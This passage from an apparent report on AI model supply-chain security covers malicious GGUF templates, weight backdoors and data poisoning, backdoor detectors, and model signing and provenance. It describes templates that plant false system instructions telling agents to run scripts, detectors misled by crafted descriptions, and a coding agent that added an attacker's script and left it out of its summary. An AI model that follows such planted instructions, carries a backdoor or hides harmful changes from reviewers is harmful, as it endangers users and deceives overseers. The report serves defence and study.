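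The second account's three models targeted agents. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands could follow this instruction without the user copying anything. Malspark did not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

A sandbox around llama.cpp would not have stopped a user from copying the Mir2k command and running it outside. The command had to find the model file on the user's disk, so it would have failed if the only copy was inside the sandbox. But an attacker could instead have the model print a command that downloads the malware.

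The "2400+ victims" in Malspark's title are downloads, and Düzgün concedes that the number of people affected may be lower. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and anyone who downloaded them before November 26 received the hidden program without the template that prints the command. After that date, a user still had to run the command to be infected. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

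The scan could also have missed attacks. Malspark examined 572,184 templates without running them, so it might not have recognised a well-disguised instruction. It did not test how the models behave, so it could not detect a backdoor in the weights, and it covered only public repositories on one hub. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but that a copy was still available on Ollama's site, with 173 downloads. The copy's SHA-256 hash matched that of a malicious file from the scan, so Cornelißen could identify it without downloading the model.

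### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker creates a backdoor in the weights by training the model on examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) did this to models that use tools. The backdoor worked in more than 94% of attempts with the trigger, and scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. With triggers of two or three words, it activated by mistake on at most 0.3% of ordinary requests.

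Passing tests on typical inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. If a trigger appears in a share p of letters, the chance that n test letters include it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the trigger is a phrase that appears in one letter in 10,000, a test on 500 letters has about a 5% chance of including it. The company would need about 30,000 letters to raise that chance to 95%, and someone would still have to notice the bad summary.

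Safety training does not reliably remove such behaviour either. In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* that backdoors could survive the standard methods of the time. Later research has focused on how attackers might plant backdoors and how to detect them.

Detection also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two results about classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. The first uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a hidden check that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester without the private key cannot find an input that activates the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature. This works for any classifier, but only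 against testers who see only its answers. Someone who examined the model's internals might find the added check.

The second result is that even testers who have the full model and its training data cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one, provided that a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof applies to some simple types of network with random inner layers, and no comparable proof exists for large language models. Together, the two results rule out a general test that uses only a model's answers and is guaranteed to find any backdoor, but they do not imply that every backdoor is undetectable.

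### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by slipping poisoned documents into an honest developer's training data. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 such documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. In their main experiments the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, so the number may not apply to subtler behaviour. But the finding undermines the assumption that a larger training set protects a model by diluting the poison.

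Under some conditions, diluting the training data that carries a backdoor makes the backdoor stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the same model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction, the resulting model answered in German to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

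Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so training can attribute the German to either. It favours the task, which does not come up in ordinary conversation. The clean examples have the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. The paper expresses this in a simple formula:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

L is the share of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present. There are nₚ poisoned and n꜀ clean examples, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how strongly the original model weighs against attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values of 50 and 1,500 for a and c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it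 to 0.76. The researchers chose these values to illustrate the idea, so the similarity to the 72% is not independent evidence for the formula.

The effect also appeared with more harmful behaviour. The researchers took examples of a model cheating on tasks and paired each with a prompt that asked it to cheat. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the model without this training. The rate rose to 15.7% when the cheating examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks. When the clean data was mathematics problems instead, the rate was 6.0%.

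This weakens one use of provenance records. A company could check each dataset listed in a record, find each one harmless, and still train a backdoor into its model by combining them. Clarke and colleagues worked with two small language models, mostly with a light form of fine-tuning, and did not test training a model from scratch. In the German experiment, they also needed at least several hundred poisoned examples, however much clean data they added.

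### How well current detectors work

Some recent detectors examine how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reads a one-page summary of the change. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses a statistical test instead. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs only the model's answers. The method either feeds each answer back as the next prompt or repeats the same prompt, and checks for signs of a trigger.

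| Method | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads a summary of the weight change | 40 of 47 models (85%) | 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%) |
| Statistical test of the weight change | All models | 2 of 6 clean models from a different training method |
| The same test after rescaling | All 50 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Answers fed back as prompts | 2.16% of rounds | 2 of 1,185 rounds (0.17%) |
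| Same prompt repeated | 0.83% of rounds | 0 of 1,200 rounds |

The low figures for the methods that use only answers are rates per round, and a tester can run many rounds. If rounds were independent and every model behaved like the average, 100 rounds of feeding answers back would detect about 89% of backdoors and raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean models. But the models differed a great deal. Feeding answers back worked best on Qwen3, where repeating the same prompt found nothing.

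The statistical test's low error rate may not hold for models trained differently. Its false alarms came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rescaling removed these false alarms, but six models are too few to establish an error rate for the variety of models on a hub.

The language model in the first row was easy to mislead. In the tested backdoors, the backdoored model replaced web addresses in its answers with different ones. When the researchers' instructions described this replacement as intended, the language model flagged only 1 of the 47. An auditor who copied a publisher's own description into the instructions could therefore unknowingly cause it to miss a backdoor.

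*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a signal for every backdoored model tested, and in one experiment the signal appeared before the backdoor worked reliably. These results are encouraging, but they do not establish how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model.

The small company could use some of these tools on a stranger's fine-tuned model, because it can compare that model with the original. Testing the weight change helps much less with the original itself, because if the developer, or someone who poisoned its data, planted a backdoor during the first training run, there is no clean earlier version to compare it with. In all these studies, the researchers also knew what they had planted, whereas a real attacker can test a new backdoor against the published detectors before releasing it.

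### A genuine model from a distrusted publisher

A signature is least reassuring when the user distrusts the signer. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The concerns in the report do not depend on anyone having tampered with the files. A valid signature on a Qwen model would only confirm that it came from Alibaba, which is the kind of publisher the committees worry about.

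The committees argue that a company that adopts a model also takes on its trainers' priorities and choices, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They warn that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Their report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The report's recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and a standard for recording where models come from, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

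Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. Chinese experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, had earlier called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The committees acknowledge that the models are popular because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough.

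Running a model on American servers addresses concerns about data but not about behaviour. The finding on insecure code is relevant to behaviour, but it doesn't prove there is a deliberate backdoor, because training a model to avoid political subjects might affect its other answers in ways nobody planned. The flaw is just as dangerous for a company that uses the code, whether or not it was deliberate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that widespread use of Chinese systems spreads vulnerabilities "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

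A company can test for this problem by giving the model the same programming task with and without the sensitive words and comparing the code. It cannot test for every trigger this way, and the same is true of American models. A rule based on the publisher's country may still make sense for the most sensitive work, where even a small chance of sabotage is too much. For customer support, strictly limiting what the model can do seems more proportionate.

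Any such rule requires companies to know which model they are using. Anysphere built the main model in its programming tool, Cursor, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Bot Mutiny reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the original model. A reliable record of what Cursor's model was built from would have revealed the connection, but not how the model behaves.

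### Controlling what happens to the output

Since testing can miss a hidden behaviour, a company should also limit what a bad answer can do. An agent should have only the tools its task requires. In Fogel and colleagues' mock shop, the agent leaked the card details through a tool that runs any code in the browser. An agent that could only fill in the shop's own form and press its buttons could not have leaked them that way. Limits on network addresses and credentials block other ways. ThreatRoundup advises against letting a local agent run commands on a computer with the user's real accounts, and suggests a disposable virtual machine instead.

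Even a disposable machine does not protect people who later use what the agent made there. Fogel and colleagues also asked a programming agent to prepare a web application for release. It did the work properly but added a line that loaded the attacker's script in the browser of anyone who opened the application. The agent's explanation did not mention that line. A reviewer has to read the changed files, because a summary from the same model may leave out the harmful part.

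A user should see the exact text of each command before it runs and refuse any that they don't understand. People who have to approve hundreds of commands a day will probably stop reading them, so a company might let a short list of harmless commands run automatically and keep human approval for those that download programs, send data or change permissions.

Testing before use is still worthwhile, particularly against attackers who want many victims. These attackers need a trigger that users will type in normal use, such as a request for references, and realistic test tasks have a fair chance of containing it. The tests should use the same quantised file, template and settings as daily work. For an agent, the tester should supply false card numbers and passwords and record every connection the agent attempts, because in the mock shop the purchase looked normal and the theft showed up in the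 network record.

The small company can remove almost all of the template risk. llama.cpp can load a template from a separate file, so an employee can read the developer's own template and use it instead of the one in the GGUF file. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, can also rebuild a file with the same weights but without the hidden instructions and extra bytes. The company would then need to pin the rebuilt file's hash.

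The model could still produce a misleading summary. The program that displays the summaries should show them as plain text, so that a hidden link cannot load anything. An employee should regularly compare some summaries with the original letters. A keyword search, which does not depend on the model, could also find every letter containing words such as "burn" or "injury" so that someone can read it in full.

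## Does signing reduce supply-chain risk? The argument and the evidence

Nobody can tell from a signature how a model will behave. Signing has a narrower purpose, which is to stop attackers from altering a developer's release or passing off their own files as the developer's. It succeeds only if five premises hold:

- Many attacks replace or alter files after the developer has published them.
- Developers sign their releases.
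- Users check each signature against the right signer.
- Attackers do not control the signing process.
- Attackers cannot get an unsigned release accepted instead.

Signing stops an attack only if all five conditions hold. If each held in 80% of the cases where the earlier ones did, signing would stop about a third of attacks (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

### The case for signing

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* argues that AI agents have increased the harm a tampered model can do. An agent can use other systems, so one altered model can do damage far beyond its own answers. Google (2023) cited PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers edited an open model to state a false fact and uploaded it under a name very similar to the original developer's. Google argued that, with signing, a tampered model would either fail verification or lead investigators to the attacker. However, the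 signature might not identify the attacker, who can sign using a throwaway e-mail account.

Google (2025) also says that Sigstore's design prevents attackers from giving different users different models. A public log makes this easier to detect, but only for users who check that the signature on their own copy is in the log. Attackers can still give a different model to anyone who doesn't check.

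The Coalition for Secure AI also expects signing to make developers more accountable. A signed claim about a model has a named author, so if the claim proves false, users can stop believing that author's other claims. Developers with good security should then win more customers. The coalition goes too far in claiming that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help a developer show that a harmful copy came from someone else, but it also makes it harder for the developer to deny that a flawed model is its own.

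Signing could also speed up the response to an attack. If signed records list the data used to build each of a company's models, the company can search those records for a poisoned public dataset instead of asking every supplier. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) quotes Mihai Maruseac, a Google engineer, who argues that such records would let investigators inspect the supply chain immediately.

This benefit does not require all five premises, because the records are useful even after an attack has succeeded. In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of a Python library from Ultralytics, which develops some of the YOLO models. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that the first malicious versions came from the project's own release workflow and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded later versions with a leaked access token, and those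 had no attestations, so investigators could tell how each version had been published.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, concedes that on a normal day a signature adds almost nothing noticeable to an encrypted download and a pinned hash. The signature matters when someone breaks into a build server or swaps a file on a mirror site.

### The case against relying on it

Most critics accept the cryptography but doubt that signing helps much in practice. PyPI's documentation warns that users may be tempted to treat an attestation as proof that a package is trustworthy, when it only shows where the package came from. Pearcy (2025) points out in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that the malicious SolarWinds software went undetected for months partly because it had a valid signature. Since a signature can make an attack harder to spot, Pearcy recommends scanning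 models as well as signing them. Pearcy was writing on behalf of HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS and sells a scanner, but the SolarWinds example supports the advice.

Security professionals are divided too. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 of them from 13 organisations. Ten thought signing by itself was a strong enough guarantee of where software came from. Seven considered it a supplement to other measures, such as records of how the software was built. Four described it as a formality to satisfy customers, managers or regulators. Some people held more than one view, so the counts add up to more than 18.

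The two sides mostly agree on what a signature proves. They disagree mainly about how often the other conditions hold in practice, which researchers can measure.

### How often attackers alter published files

Kalu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that roughly 25% of publicly reported attacks on software supply chains between 2010 and 2021 exploited missing or misused signing. This is a rough upper limit on what better signing could have prevented in those years. The figure includes attacks that used stolen certificates, which a user's signature check would not have stopped.

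The share may be lower for models. In the documented attacks through model hubs, attackers mostly uploaded their own files from their own accounts rather than altering developers' releases. Signatures help against such uploads only if the user expects a particular signer.

### How many releases have signatures

The best comparison of signing rates is now a few years old. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) counted signatures from 2015 to 2023 on four sites with different policies, including only packages with at least five versions. On Hugging Face, it counted signed commits (individual changes to a repository), since developers there don't sign whole releases. The table gives the results for 2023.

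| Site | Policy on signing | Signed | Valid signatures among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images) | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (models) | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Of about 2 million commits on Hugging Face that year, roughly 1,240 were signed, and 296 of those signatures were valid. Hugging Face does not publish its users' signing keys and refused to share them with the researchers, so they had to rely on the hub's own "verified" label. They could not find out why the other signatures failed.

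Signing rates changed with the sites' policies. On PyPI, they fell after March 2018, when the site removed the parts of its pages that encouraged signing. On Docker Hub, they rose after a 2019 update that made more information about each image visible. News of attacks had no clear effect. Signing did not noticeably increase on any of the sites after the SolarWinds attack. A 2019 break-in at Docker Hub forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts but made little difference to signing there.

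On the three sites where signing was optional, developers who had signed a package once were about 40 times as likely to sign its next version. Because the researchers studied only four sites, they cannot rule out other explanations for the differences between them. But the pattern suggests a hub that wants signed models should require signatures or create them by default, rather than wait for developers to respond to the next attack.

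Maven requires packages to be signed, but more than a quarter of its signatures were invalid. Nearly all the failures involved public keys that had expired, were missing or were otherwise unusable. All of Docker Hub's signatures were valid because its tool creates each one automatically and does not let users upload a bad one. Keyless signing should avoid many of Maven's problems.

Software registries have since made signing easier. Nesbitt reports that npm has created provenance records by default since July 2025 for packages that developers publish through a registered workflow. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found signed provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. The samples contained only packages with regular releases, so the rate for all of npm is probably lower. The figures still show that signing can become common without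 being compulsory if publishing tools do it automatically.

### What model hubs do today

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue and shown a "Signed" badge on the model's page. One of its examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A user who verifies that copy learns that NVIDIA released the files, but not whether Meta has confirmed that they match the original.

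OpenSSF names Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, as another hub that has integrated OMS. But in July 2025 it described the work as an experiment and a prototype, and Pearcy wrote that month that Google was still prototyping the feature. Developers would upload models as usual, and Kaggle would automatically sign each one with the developer's Kaggle identity. A fake account would get a valid signature too, so OpenSSF is too optimistic when it argues that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a fake account.

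Hugging Face checks one kind of signature, a GPG signature on an individual commit. The company's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that a developer can sign each commit and add the public key to their account, and the hub then marks the commit "verified". Signing is optional and the mark covers one commit rather than the whole release, so a repository can contain both signed and unsigned commits. Users cannot easily repeat the check themselves. In *Location of Public GPG Keys*, an undated discussion on the company's forum, a user asks where to find other people's keys and is told that the hub does not offer this.

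In June 2026, Hugging Face made it possible to publish from an automated workflow without a stored access token. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) compares this method to the systems at npm and PyPI. Attackers can no longer steal a long-lived token from a developer who uses it. The method identifies the uploader to the hub but does not sign the model for its users.

Neither of these features checks an OMS signature, so a user who finds a `model.sig` file in a Hugging Face repository has to verify it with a separate program.

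NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face could change this, since NVIDIA already signs its own models. When he announced the deal, Huang promised to help improve the hub's safety but did not mention signing. Maven's experience suggests that if NVIDIA made signatures compulsory, almost every developer would comply, but many signatures would be faulty unless the hub checked them at upload.

### How many users check

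All 18 professionals whom Kalu and colleagues interviewed sign the products they ship. Only three check signatures on software from outside their organisation, mainly on commercial products. The rest rely on other methods, such as scanning the code, reviewing it or keeping their own copies. One interviewee said that, as far as they knew, none of their customers verified the signatures on their container images.

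The interviewees all worked for companies that sell security products or on their company's security team. Ordinary developers probably check even less often, as Nguyen and colleagues' search of open-source code suggests.

Low rates of signing and checking reinforce each other. Schorlemmer and colleagues observe in their article on signing methods that a project with many dependencies can hardly require signatures when few packages have them. Developers then see that nobody checks and have less reason to sign. A hub could break this cycle by signing every upload, or a library such as Transformers could break it by verifying every model it loads. In 2023, Google proposed adding verification to the programs that load models.

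Users currently have to do most of the verification themselves. To verify a model from NGC, a user installs a verification program, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate and runs a command. NVIDIA instructs users to fetch the certificate from NGC, so an attacker who controlled NGC on the day of a user's first download could replace the model, signature and certificate together. The user can avoid this by confirming the certificate through another source and keeping a copy for later releases.

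### Attackers who can sign

The TanStack attackers published from the project's real workflow, so their packages had valid provenance. Santos-Grueiro found 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published this way, through the projects' own registered workflows.

An attacker may also be someone the project trusts. In 2024, a maintainer of the compression program xz added a backdoor to the archive that users download but not to the public source code. The maintainer had authority to make releases, so their signature would have been genuine, and signing alone would not have caught the backdoor. Nesbitt argues that in-toto could have caught it if the project had required the archive to match the public source.

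The signing system can also have flaws. *No, not RSA-2048*, by Chainguard, which sells secured software, describes one in Sigstore. An attacker who stole one login token should have been able to misuse it for only about ten minutes, but the flaw let them keep making valid signatures indefinitely. Chainguard reported it on November 22, 2026, and Sigstore's developers released fixes the same day.

Publishers can reduce the damage from a stolen key by giving different keys different powers. The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software registries, has four roles. Nesbitt explains them as follows:

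- The root keys, which stay offline, decide which keys are valid for the other roles.
- The targets key signs the list of files and their hashes.
- The snapshot key signs a statement of which version of all these lists is current.
- The timestamp key, the only one that has to be online, signs a short-lived confirmation that the snapshot is fresh.

An attacker who breaks into the registry's online servers gets only the timestamp key, which cannot add a file or change a hash. Users' programs also notice if the version number goes backwards or the confirmation expires, so the attacker cannot keep sending an old release. An OMS signature alone does not prevent this. The protection depends on keeping the other keys offline, which is harder for a hub that publishes thousands of new models a day.

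### Attackers who avoid signing

An attacker can bypass signing if users accept unsigned releases. On March 31, 2026, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a popular JavaScript library, and published two malicious versions. Earlier releases had come from the project's registered workflow with provenance records, but npm accepted the malicious versions without them.

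pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has had an optional rule against this since November 2025. It ranks releases by the evidence that comes with them. A release from a registered workflow ranks highest, followed by one with only a provenance record and then one with neither. If any earlier release of a package had stronger evidence, pnpm refuses the new one.

Santos-Grueiro examined how well this works. The rule can catch an attack only if the package had some evidence before the attack. In a census of 1,654 attacked npm packages, 289 (17.5%) had such evidence. Because a few large campaigns dominate the census, the figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.5% to 43.9%. Without the two campaigns that contributed most, the share falls to 9.3%.

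The study also reconstructed 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI, in which attackers used stolen accounts or tokens to publish 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 of them. But it checks only whether a release has evidence, not whose evidence it is, and the attackers had enough access to get 15 of the 17 past it by adding evidence. For 13 of those, a provenance record from the attackers' own repository would have been enough. For the other two, the attackers controlled the maintainer's account and could have registered a different workflow.

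The rule also blocked releases from honest developers. Under it, pnpm 10 could not install the latest version of 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. One security fix from 2023 caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. A maintainer of semver, a package that compares version numbers, had manually published the fix for an older version, and pnpm reported that release as a possible takeover.

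Users respond to such false alarms by making exceptions, which can let malicious releases through. The developers of axios had published a legitimate release, 0.30.3, without provenance. A user who exempted the whole package to install it would also have accepted the attacker's 0.30.4. Santos-Grueiro found 290 public projects that exempt whole packages, and recommends exempting only exact versions.

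A user can instead pin the signer and ask for an alert when it changes. Santos-Grueiro tried this on 165 packages with at least two keyless-signed releases, and 125 of them (75.8%) raised an alert. Most alerts had a harmless cause. A workflow's certificate names the branch or tag it ran from, so a project that creates a new tag for each release appears to have a new signer every time. When the comparison ignored branches and tags, only 23 packages (13.9%) raised alerts.

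These pins caught none of the 41 malicious releases, because the pins compared only signed releases and none of the 41 had a keyless signature. A stricter policy accepts only releases with evidence from a repository that the project has used before. It rejected the same 17 releases as pnpm's rule, and the attackers could not have satisfied it from a repository of their own.

Developers can close npm's route for unsigned uploads by refusing all uploads that use access tokens. This would have stopped slightly more malicious releases. It would have blocked the 20 that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 from accounts they had taken over.

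The most effective measure in the study was waiting before installing new releases, which requires no signatures. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a user who always waited one day would have avoided 36 of the 41, and one who always waited a week would have avoided 40. pnpm's rule would still have been useful alongside the one-day wait, because it flagged the five releases that the wait would have let through.

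| Measure | Malicious releases stopped, out of 41 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm's rule | 17, or 2 if attackers had added evidence | Blocks some honest releases, including security fixes |
| Pins on the signer, as tested | 0 | Alerts on 75.8% of eligible packages |
| Only evidence from the project's known repository | 17 | Developers can't publish fixes by hand |
| No uploads with access tokens | 20 | Developers must log in or use a registered workflow |
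| Strict one-day delay | 36 | Security fixes arrive a day late |

The delay works only if someone else finds the malicious code in the meantime. Several companies inspect new packages within minutes, so a user who waits benefits from their work. The delay would probably also have worked against the TanStack packages, which researchers found within about 20 minutes.

The study may overstate how much pnpm's rule can catch, because registries had deleted the malicious releases and Santos-Grueiro had to assume that some of them lacked evidence. The 12 reconstructed attacks also exclude cases in which the attacker controlled the project's workflow, where no measure that relies on evidence would have helped.

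### What applies to models

The 17.5% figure is unlikely to hold for models. If signatures on Hugging Face are still nearly as rare as in 2023, far fewer models have earlier evidence for a program to compare with. Models also have shorter histories. A software project publishes dozens of versions under one name, but a developer often releases each new model under a new name, so a program has nothing earlier to compare it with.

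The attacks also differ in that the malicious npm releases came from stolen accounts of real projects, while most known malicious models came from accounts the attackers had opened themselves. A rule that looks for a sudden change in a publisher's habits would not detect those models.

The findings about signer pins do apply to AI models. When a laboratory signs its models through a workflow, each certificate may contain a different tag, so a user who pins the full identity would get a false alarm with each release. The user should pin only the repository and workflow, and accept any tag.

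Waiting to adopt a new release is less risky with models than with software, because a new model rarely contains an urgent security fix. It may also offer less protection. The model Ali and Case found that allowed remote control had been on Hugging Face for three days, so a one-day delay would not have kept it out. Waiting a week gives a company some protection against harmful code, which scanners may eventually find, but almost none against a backdoor in the weights, which could stay hidden for years.

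Linux distributions such as Debian satisfy most of the premises. According to Nesbitt, Debian accepts source code only from a vetted group of packagers, builds it on its own machines and signs the result, and users' computers check the signature automatically. A hub that lets anyone upload a model can't work this way. A company can do something similar on a small scale by keeping an internal store of models that its own staff have checked and signed, and allowing its computers to load models only from there.

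### Which checks would have changed known incidents

The table covers eight incidents that involved models or a model hub. "Integrity" means comparing the files with a hash or signature from the account that uploaded them. "Identity" means accepting only publishers whom the user has confirmed outside the hub. "Provenance" refers to whether a record of how the release was made would have helped a user who did not know which publisher to expect.

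| Incident | Safe loading | Isolation | Integrity | Identity | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, 2023 (demonstration) | No | No | No | Yes | Possibly |
| Abandoned account names, 2025 (demonstration) | Probably | Partly | Yes, with an earlier pin | Yes | No |
| Fake OpenAI model, May 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
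| Qwen2 imitations, autumn 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Fake Llama model that JFrog investigated, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mir2k's GGUF models, November 2026 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| GGUF models aimed at agents, November 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Users of the fake OpenAI model ran a script by hand, so a safe file format would not have protected them, but a virtual machine with no passwords stored on it would have. Some of the Qwen2 malware could escape from a container, so whether isolation worked depended on the type of sandbox. A user who had pinned an early Mir2k file would have avoided the malicious command in the later template, but not the program hidden in the file. Identity checks could have prevented the July intrusion only if Hugging Face had refused datasets from strangers.

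Checking identity would have changed seven of the eight outcomes, but most of those checks didn't require a signature. In most cases, a user could have avoided the malicious release by following a link from the real developer's website or by refusing unknown accounts. A signature would have revealed an impostor whose account name was exactly right only in the cases involving abandoned account names. A strict identity rule also has a major drawback, because it excludes almost every quantised copy made by someone the user does not know.

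Signatures are best at preventing an attacker from altering a developer's published files in place, but none of the eight cases involved that attack. Provenance records would have added little because the attackers built most of the malicious releases themselves and could have supplied accurate records of doing so.

The table can't show how common each type of incident is, because these incidents are not a representative sample. Researchers found most of the real attacks by searching public hubs for harmful code or instructions, and nearly all the cases come from Hugging Face. The table therefore favours safe loading and isolation, which work against code. Several of the reports come from companies that sell scanners or other security products. The two demonstrations show only what is possible, and the six real attacks all date from 2026.

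The sample is probably most misleading about altered releases. If an attacker replaced a popular model with a copy that behaved almost identically, users could detect it only with a trusted hash or signature, and few have one. A backdoor from the developer's own training data would be even harder to find. Companies also have little reason to publicise sabotage by their own staff, such as the ByteDance case. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that attackers don't tamper with published models.
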